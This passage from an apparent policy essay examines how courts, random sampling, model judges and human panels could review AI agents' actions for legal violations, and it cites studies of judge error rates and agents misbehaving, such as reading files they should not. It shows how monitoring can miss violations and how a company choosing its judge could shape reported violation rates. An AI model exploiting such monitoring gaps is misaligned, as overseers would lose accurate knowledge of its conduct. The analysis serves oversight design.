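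Evidence about an AI system as a whole can be hard to get. In May 2026, a magistrate judge ruled that Workday did not have to give the plaintiffs the data from its bias tests, because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. The plaintiffs also could not make Workday produce its customers' applicant data, since Workday had no right to obtain it on demand. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, advise companies to put lawyers in charge of such testing to keep it confidential. The court may therefore never see some of the best evidence of how often a system discriminates. Workday now argues that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, but it also says that the data the plaintiffs obtained did not include applicants' ages.

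Some harms are too small for anyone to sue over alone. If a shopping agent overpaid by $5 on each of ten million purchases, its users would lose $50 million in total, but filing a case in federal court costs about $400. A class action can combine such claims if they have enough in common, though Workday disputes that the claims against it do. Many arbitration clauses forbid class actions. Unlike copyright owners, the agent's users would usually have no right to a minimum payment of $750 each, so a lawyer would have little reason to take a single claim. Courts are therefore much more likely to hear about a chatbot's part in a death than about a small mistake that an agent repeats ten million times, even though the mistake would be easier to correct with a single ruling.

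## Reviewing far more AI actions than courts can: random samples and model judges

Courts can judge an action only if somebody sues over it. A reviewer with access to an AI system's records could instead draw actions at random, including the many that nobody complained about, which would remove the selection effect. But random sampling does not make each review cheaper, and detecting rare violations can take millions of reviews. Model judges, AI models that decide whether an action meets a written standard, are cheap enough to do that many, but it is difficult to establish that their verdicts are right.

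### Random samples of lawsuits

Robert Parker, a federal judge in Texas, used random sampling to handle thousands of claims by workers and their families against makers of asbestos insulation. Parker (1990), in *Cimino v. Raymark Industries, Inc.*, noted that 448 members of the group had already died waiting. Trying ten claims a week would have taken another four and a half years. Parker therefore had juries set damages in 160 randomly chosen cases and ruled that each remaining plaintiff should receive the average award for the same disease.

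| Disease | Claims | Claims in the sample | Average award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mesothelioma | 32 | 15 | $1,224,333 |
| Lung cancer | 186 | 25 | $545,200 |
| Other cancers | 58 | 20 | $917,785 |
| Asbestosis | 1,050 | 50 | $543,783 |
| Pleural disease | 972 | 50 | $558,900 |

A statistics expert testified that the sample closely matched the remaining claims on twelve characteristics, including age, smoking and years of exposure, but the appeal court still overturned the plan. *Cimino v. Raymark Industries, Inc* (Garwood, 1998) held that Texas law required proof of what had caused each plaintiff's illness and what each had lost, and that the defendant had a constitutional right to have a jury decide both. The juries had awarded nothing in 12 of the 160 sample cases. If the same share of the other 2,128 plaintiffs deserved nothing, about 160 people would have received more than half a million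 dollars each by mistake. The court also reversed the awards in the sample itself, because the trial court had told those juries to assume that the plaintiffs' exposure was enough to cause their illnesses.

Garwood objected to making a company pay one person based on evidence about other people. That objection is much weaker against using a sample to estimate how often an AI system breaches a standard, since nobody's compensation would depend on the estimate. However, Parker's random sample was drawn only from people who had sued, so it excluded workers who never did. Reviewers could use an AI agent's records to sample the conduct itself, as the Harvard researchers did with New York's hospital records.

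### Test trials

Courts more often handle large groups of similar claims with test trials, known as bellwethers. The judge or the parties choose a few cases, often not at random, and the verdicts help both sides value the rest. In *In re Chevron U.S.A.* (Parker 1997), an appeal court that by then included Parker let a trial of thirty selected plaintiffs go ahead, but did not allow the results to affect the other claims. Each side had picked fifteen of the plaintiffs, so the court had no reason to think they represented the group.

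The defendant can also settle a test case after it is chosen. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) describes a Los Angeles trial meant to test two teenagers' claims that social media companies had designed their apps to be addictive. Meta settled with one of them days before the trial and with the other on 30 October, two days after jury selection began, leaving Snap as the only defendant. In the first such trial, which ended in March, a jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million. The next two teenagers chosen for trial settled or dropped their claims, and the first school district chosen settled with all the companies. Of these six plaintiffs, only one obtained a verdict against Meta.

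Choosing test cases at random would not solve this problem. Suppose a judge draws 100 cases at random, and the company was negligent in 30 of them. If the company settles 20 of those 30, juries will find negligence in only 10 of the remaining 80 cases, or 12.5%. Reviewing a random sample of the AI system's records would avoid this distortion, as long as an outsider drew the sample and the company could not withdraw anything from it. The company would still decide which records to keep, unless the law required it to keep them all.

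### How many actions people would have to review

If a share *p* of all actions are violations, the chance that *n* random actions include none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. Reviewers who find no violations in *n* random actions can therefore say with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below about 3/*n*. The table assumes five minutes per review.

| Random actions reviewed without finding a violation | Upper limit on the violation rate | Time needed |
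|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 25 hours |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 2,500 hours |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 250,000 hours |

The reviews in the last row would take about 125 people a full year. They would take 2,400 people a year if each review lasted 1.6 hours, the time Studdert and colleagues' reviewers spent on each malpractice file.

Even a good system could easily fail such a test. If the reviewers find one violation, the limit rises to about 4.7/*n*, so they would need 4.7 million reviews to bring it down to one in a million. A system whose true rate is one in two million has a 22% chance of having no violations in three million reviews. If the true rate is one in ten million, the chance is 74%.

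Even if reviewers show that the violation rate is below one in a million, OpenAI's models could still commit tens of thousands of violations a year. That limit applies only to the model and the uses that the reviewers sampled, so a new version needs a new sample. If an agent does a thousand kinds of task equally often, three million reviews include only about 3,000 of each kind, which is enough to show only that the violation rate for that kind is below one in a thousand.

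Reviewers can save work by sampling more heavily where violations are more likely, as long as they correct their estimates for the uneven sampling. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling*, a 2026 paper on content moderation, describes a system that does this. Machine learning helps choose which posts to sample, a language model labels them, and the estimate corrects for each post's chance of selection. The estimate also gives more weight to posts that more people saw. Reviewers of AI agents could similarly give more weight to actions that put more money or more people at risk.

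Reviewing a larger share of suspicious actions helps only to the extent that the filter flagging them is accurate. Suppose the filter flags 10,000 of a million actions, and reviewers check 1,000 of those and 1,000 of the rest. They find 100 violations among the flagged actions and none among the others. That suggests about 1,000 violations among all the flagged actions, but there could still be up to 2,970 among the 990,000 that the filter passed (3/1,000 of them). Most of the uncertainty comes from the actions the filter passed, and the only way to reduce it is to review more of them.

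### Why most flags can be false

A model judge reads the standard and a record of what the AI system did, then gives a verdict and often its reasons. It could review every action rather than a sample. But when violations are rare, even a fairly accurate judge will be wrong about most of the actions it flags. Suppose that one action in 100,000 is a violation, and that the judge detects 90% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of acceptable actions. Out of ten million actions, it would correctly flag 90 violations and wrongly flag about 100,000 acceptable actions.

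| | Violations | Acceptable actions |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 99,999 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,899,901 |
| **Total** | **100** | **9,999,900** |

Only about one flag in 1,100 is correct. Mello and Hemenway's comparison of malpractice claims to screening for a rare disease applies here. An AI company that punished or retrained its system after every flag would mostly be discouraging acceptable behaviour.

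The judge would still be very useful for finding violations. At five minutes per action, about four people could check all the flags in a year and find 90 of the 100 violations, whereas checking all ten million actions would take more than 400 people. Learning that the judge had missed the other ten would be much harder. If reviewers checked a million of the unflagged actions at random and found no violations, they could conclude only that the judge had missed fewer than about 30.

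A second model judge helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If the two judges' errors were independent, the second would cut the false flags to about 1,000 and keep 81 of the 90 correct ones. If it repeated half of the first judge's false flags, about 50,000 would remain.

People who only want to know the violation rate could try to correct the judge's count without checking every flag. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends having people label some of the same material as the judge, so that they can estimate its error rates. If the judge flags a share *m* of all actions, detects a share *d* of violations and wrongly flags a share *f* of acceptable actions, the violation rate is

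(*m* − *f*)/(*d* − *f*).

In the example, *m* is 1.00089%, *d* is 90% and *f* is 1%, so the formula gives the correct rate of 0.001%. But if *f* is really 1.1% and the people checking the judge measure it as 1%, the formula gives a violation rate of 0.11%, more than 100 times too high. To measure *f* to within one in 100,000, they would have to label about 380 million actions. It would take far less work to review three million random actions without the judge, which would turn up about 30 violations, enough for a reasonable estimate of the rate. The correction is much more useful when violations are common.

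### How often model judges agree with people

At least one recent model judge had a higher false alarm rate than the one in the example. *PROBE* (2026), a paper on whether AI agents that use software tools comply with policies, compared a model judge with two of the paper's authors, who separately labelled 208 examples covering four policies and disagreed about only one. The judge found violations in 77% of the other 207, while the human reviewers found them in 20%. It caught 38 of the 42 real violations, or about 90%, as in the example. But it also wrongly flagged 121 of the 165 acceptable actions, or 73%. Unclear policies don't explain these errors, because the two reviewers agreed almost perfectly.

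Other model judges have done much better. For *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test for undesirable behaviour in chatbots, six people labelled responses that a model judge had also labelled. They agreed with the judge 87% of the time and with each other 89%. In *SciIntBench* (2026), a test of whether models respect the norms of research integrity, two model judges agreed with each other on 96% of about 20,500 responses. Three people then checked 1,000 responses. Agreement among people and between people and models was lowest when the request was covert.

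How well model judges perform seems to depend heavily on the type of question. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared three model judges with people on 200 examples of coding agents' work. The judges agreed closely with people on concrete checks, such as whether an agent had read files it should not have or had used too many resources. They did worse at deciding whether an agent had followed its instructions, because that required tracking everything it did through a long log. Whether an agent took reasonable care also often depends on its whole course of conduct.

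Researchers tend to fill such tests with difficult or suspicious examples, so a judge may make far fewer mistakes on ordinary actions. It would need to if violations are rare. If one action in 100,000 were a violation, a judge that wrongly flagged only one ordinary action in 1,000 would still produce about 100 false flags for every violation.

### Vague standards and disagreement between judges

Model judges also disagree with each other, partly because they interpret the same words differently. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. They asked five open-weight models whether the responses in 1,000 real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one judge disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations.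 For a rule that responses must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in more than 85%.

He and colleagues tried two remedies borrowed from the law. The first was to tell the judges how to interpret a rule, for example narrowly by its wording or broadly by its purpose. This usually reduced disagreement on the five most disputed rules, though the effect varied by rule. The second was to rewrite the rules. One rule said that responses must "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty. Changing it to say that responses must not promote or condone these practices cut disagreement, measured by average entropy, from 0.265 to 0.027. Entropy is 0 when all the interpretations lead to the same verdict and 1 when they split evenly.

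The new wording is clearer but less demanding, since a response such as a soup recipe can avoid promoting torture without opposing it. Most people He and colleagues asked saw no substantial change of meaning in the selected rewrites, but the researchers accept that consistent verdicts may still not be what a rule's author intended. An appeal court that makes a standard more precise has authority to choose between the possible meanings and must explain its choice, whereas an automatic process that picks whichever wording produces the least disagreement has no such authority or duty.

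Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, found similar disagreement over OpenAI's model specification. They generated more than 300,000 requests that forced a choice between two values, such as doing what the user asked and being accurate. Three model judges from different companies then read the whole specification and checked 5,000 responses from OpenAI's models against it. One judge flagged 48% as violations or as unclear, and the other two flagged about 36% each. Each pair of judges agreed on 68% to 77% of the responses.

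A parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model provided one. One judge found no violation because everything in the curriculum was correct, but another held that leaving out established science broke the duty to be accurate. Both readings of the specification are defensible.

Disagreement among the judges can change the apparent violation rate a great deal. Among the requests that divided OpenAI's models most, a majority of the judges flagged the responses of all five models 9.7% of the time. Counting a flag from any one judge raised the figure to 49.4%. Zhang and colleagues sought out hard cases, so these figures are a poor guide to ordinary requests. But a company that could choose its judge, or how to combine several, would have a lot of control over its reported violation rate.

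A much more detailed standard can remove most of the disagreement. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) presents long definitions of harassment, hate speech and non-violent crime, written for content moderation at Cisco. The harassment definition is more than 300 lines long, with worked examples and rulings on borderline cases. When models from different companies disagreed about a conversation, AI traced the disagreement to a gap in the definition and drafted a change for a person to approve. The table shows how often three people or three models using the same definition did not all agree on whether someone in a conversation intended harm.

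| Category | Three people, per 1,000 conversations | Three models, per 1,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 43 | 38 |
| Non-violent crime | 301 | 84 |
| Hate speech | 23 | 14 |

On real ChatGPT conversations, the long definitions reduced disagreement between leading models to fewer than 3 in 1,000. With one-paragraph definitions, the rate had been as high as 66 in 1,000 for some models and categories. Berlin and Swanda think people struggle to keep such a long document in mind and fall back on intuition. In many cases where most people and most models disagreed, the people had ignored the tests in the definition.

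This is an advantage of model judges, and it changes Kaplow's comparison of rules and standards. A 300-line rule is hard for a person to apply but not for a model, and AI can help write it. But each added ruling turns part of the standard into a rule, and someone at Cisco decides what that rule should be. The models' agreement shows that the document is clear, but not that a court would reach the same judgments.

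### Predicting what people find reasonable

*The Generative Reasonable Person* (Arbel, 2025) tested AI models on reasonableness by repeating three experiments on ordinary people's legal judgments, with models in place of the people. In one, originally run by Christopher Jaeger, people read about accidents and rated on a 21-point scale how negligent someone had been in not taking a precaution. Jaeger varied how common the precaution was and how much it cost.

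Arbel had seven models play 99 invented people. Each scenario ran in a new session so a model could not adjust its answer to fit an earlier one.

| Change in the scenario | Rise in people's negligence rating | Rise in models' negligence rating |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of people take the precaution, rather than 10% | 5.0 points | 9.7 points |
| The precaution is cheap enough to be worth taking | 1.1 points (not statistically significant) | 4.4 points |

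Like people, the models gave more weight to custom than to cost. This is fairly good evidence that they weren't just repeating legal textbooks, which usually emphasize cost more. But both factors affected the models' judgments more than they affected people's. A model that correctly identifies which facts count against a defendant can still set the decision threshold in the wrong place if it gives those facts too much weight. Arbel recommends that human judges consult the models as a reference, like a dictionary, and make the decision themselves.

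A larger comparison gave similar results. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, put 25 questions about reasonable quantities to 26 models released in 2024 and 2025, asking each question twenty times. They also surveyed 500 people, about half of whom gave reasonable quantities and the rest ideal ones. The models' answers mostly fell within the range of people's answers but varied much less. On some questions, the models' typical answer differed substantially from people's.

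| Question | People's median | Models' median |
|---|---|---|
| Days the government can detain an immigrant in order to deport them | 10 | 90 |
| Weeks a person waits for a criminal trial | 6 | 12 |
| Share of profits a carmaker spends on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |
| Months an employer can stop a former employee from working for competitors | 6 | 12 |

Patel and colleagues suggest that the models may favour governments and companies, though the researchers did not design the questions to test this. The models' answers were also slightly closer to those of men and of white, older and more educated people.

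Some of the models' answers may reflect knowledge of the law. Federal immigration law generally gives the government 90 days to deport someone after a final order, and requires detention during that time. Nearly all the models said a landlord should give 24 hours' notice before entering a flat, the period California law presumes to be reasonable. Patel and colleagues point out that the models treated a standard as a rule, but California law partly does the same, so a model can disagree with the public and still be right about the law.

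### Collections of decided examples

A model judge might do better if it could reason from decided cases, as courts do. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), which compares legal precedent with the data used to train AI, discusses aligning AI this way. *Case Repositories* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) had already proposed a way to build a collection of such cases, using requests for legal advice as its example.

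Feng and colleagues began with 33 questions, many from an online forum. In six workshops, 20 legal experts discussed which facts affected how an AI system should respond. In a question about a mobile game company that sold its users' data, one such fact was whether any users were children. A model then wrote new versions of each question by changing one of these facts at a time. Members of the public would rate possible responses, from a refusal to detailed advice, for how appropriate and how harmful they were. A system given a new question could then look up similar cases.

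Varying one fact at a time is a good way to find a decision threshold, and no court can request cases that do this. But the collection has its own selection effects. People ask an online forum about problems that worry them, so routine questions are likely to be missing. Feng and colleagues also suggest that cases may make poor precedents if people have no firm view of them or if important details are missing. Excluding such cases would produce clearer precedents but could remove many of the borderline cases that a judge most needs help with.

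Some evidence suggests that human rulings help model judges. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) tested four recent models as judges of how AI agents handle private information. Without human rulings, the models disagreed substantially about which missing details mattered. When the researchers showed them human rulings on the same request, agreement rose between every pair of models, and their verdicts moved closer to the researchers' carefully prepared labels. However, a model reviewing ten million actions would usually have to rely on rulings about different actions.

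### What a judge's verdicts should match

Measuring how often a model judge is right requires a set of correct answers. Court decisions could supply them, since the standard is a legal one, but few malpractice verdicts involve plainly careless or ordinary treatment. A model judge that matched every verdict would still be largely untested on both. Arbel also points out that models have been trained on many published cases, so a correct answer may show only that the model has memorized the result. Testing on decisions newer than the training data would avoid this, but very few of those decisions concern AI conduct.

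Lay people are a reasonable alternative, because juries consist of them. But jurors hear evidence from both sides, receive instructions on the law and discuss the case before they decide, whereas the people in the survey by Patel and colleagues took less than seven minutes to answer all 25 questions. Lay people's instincts can also conflict with the law. Jaeger's participants gave great weight to what most people do, but Learned Hand ruled in the tug case that a whole trade can be negligent. A model judge that agreed perfectly with Jaeger's participants might excuse AI companies for leaving out a cheap precaution just because their competitors had left it out too.

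Expert reviewers know more about the work, but they judge conduct by their profession's idea of good practice. They also disagree, as the doctors in the New York hospital study often did. A model cannot easily replace them in checking another model. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber and found that a model's grades differed substantially from the human examiners'. Those models are now out of date, but a newer model would need the same comparison with people before anyone could rely on its grades.

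### Fresh rulings on random actions

A defender of model judges can reply that people could produce the missing answers. A panel could hear arguments for and against an AI agent's action, receive the same instructions as a jury and decide whether the agent took reasonable care. If an outsider drew the actions at random, the rulings would not depend on who noticed a mistake, who could afford to sue or which cases a company settled. The reviews of hospital records show that this is possible.

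A few thousand rulings would be feasible. If five people each spent an hour on every action, 2,000 rulings would take 10,000 hours, or about five years of one person's work. That many rulings would be enough to expose a judge like the one in *PROBE*, whose failure was clear from about 200 examples. They would also be enough to measure a false alarm rate of 1% to within about half a percentage point.

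But if violations occurred once in 100,000 actions, a random sample of 2,000 would probably include none, so the rulings would not show how many violations the judge detects. The panels would also need to rule on actions that one or more judges had flagged, and on actions near the decision threshold, from which a judge can learn more. As long as the reviewers record how they chose each action, they can still use the rulings to estimate overall rates. They could also plant invented violations to test the judge, but real ones may be harder to spot.

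The panels would sometimes disagree. If seven panels out of ten would condemn an action, a model judge should ideally output that figure instead of a confident verdict. Juries also disagree with one another, so this uncertainty comes partly from the legal standard itself. Measuring it would require several panels to rule separately on some of the same actions.

The panels would have no legal authority unless a legislature, regulator or court gave them some. Without that authority, their rulings would be careful predictions of what a jury might decide. They would also lose much of their claim to legitimacy if an AI company appointed and paid them. A legislature could instead have a public body choose the panels and publish their reasons, and let courts review some of the rulings. If the courts reviewed a random selection as well as the rulings that companies or users appealed, they would see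 some ordinary AI conduct that had never led to a dispute.
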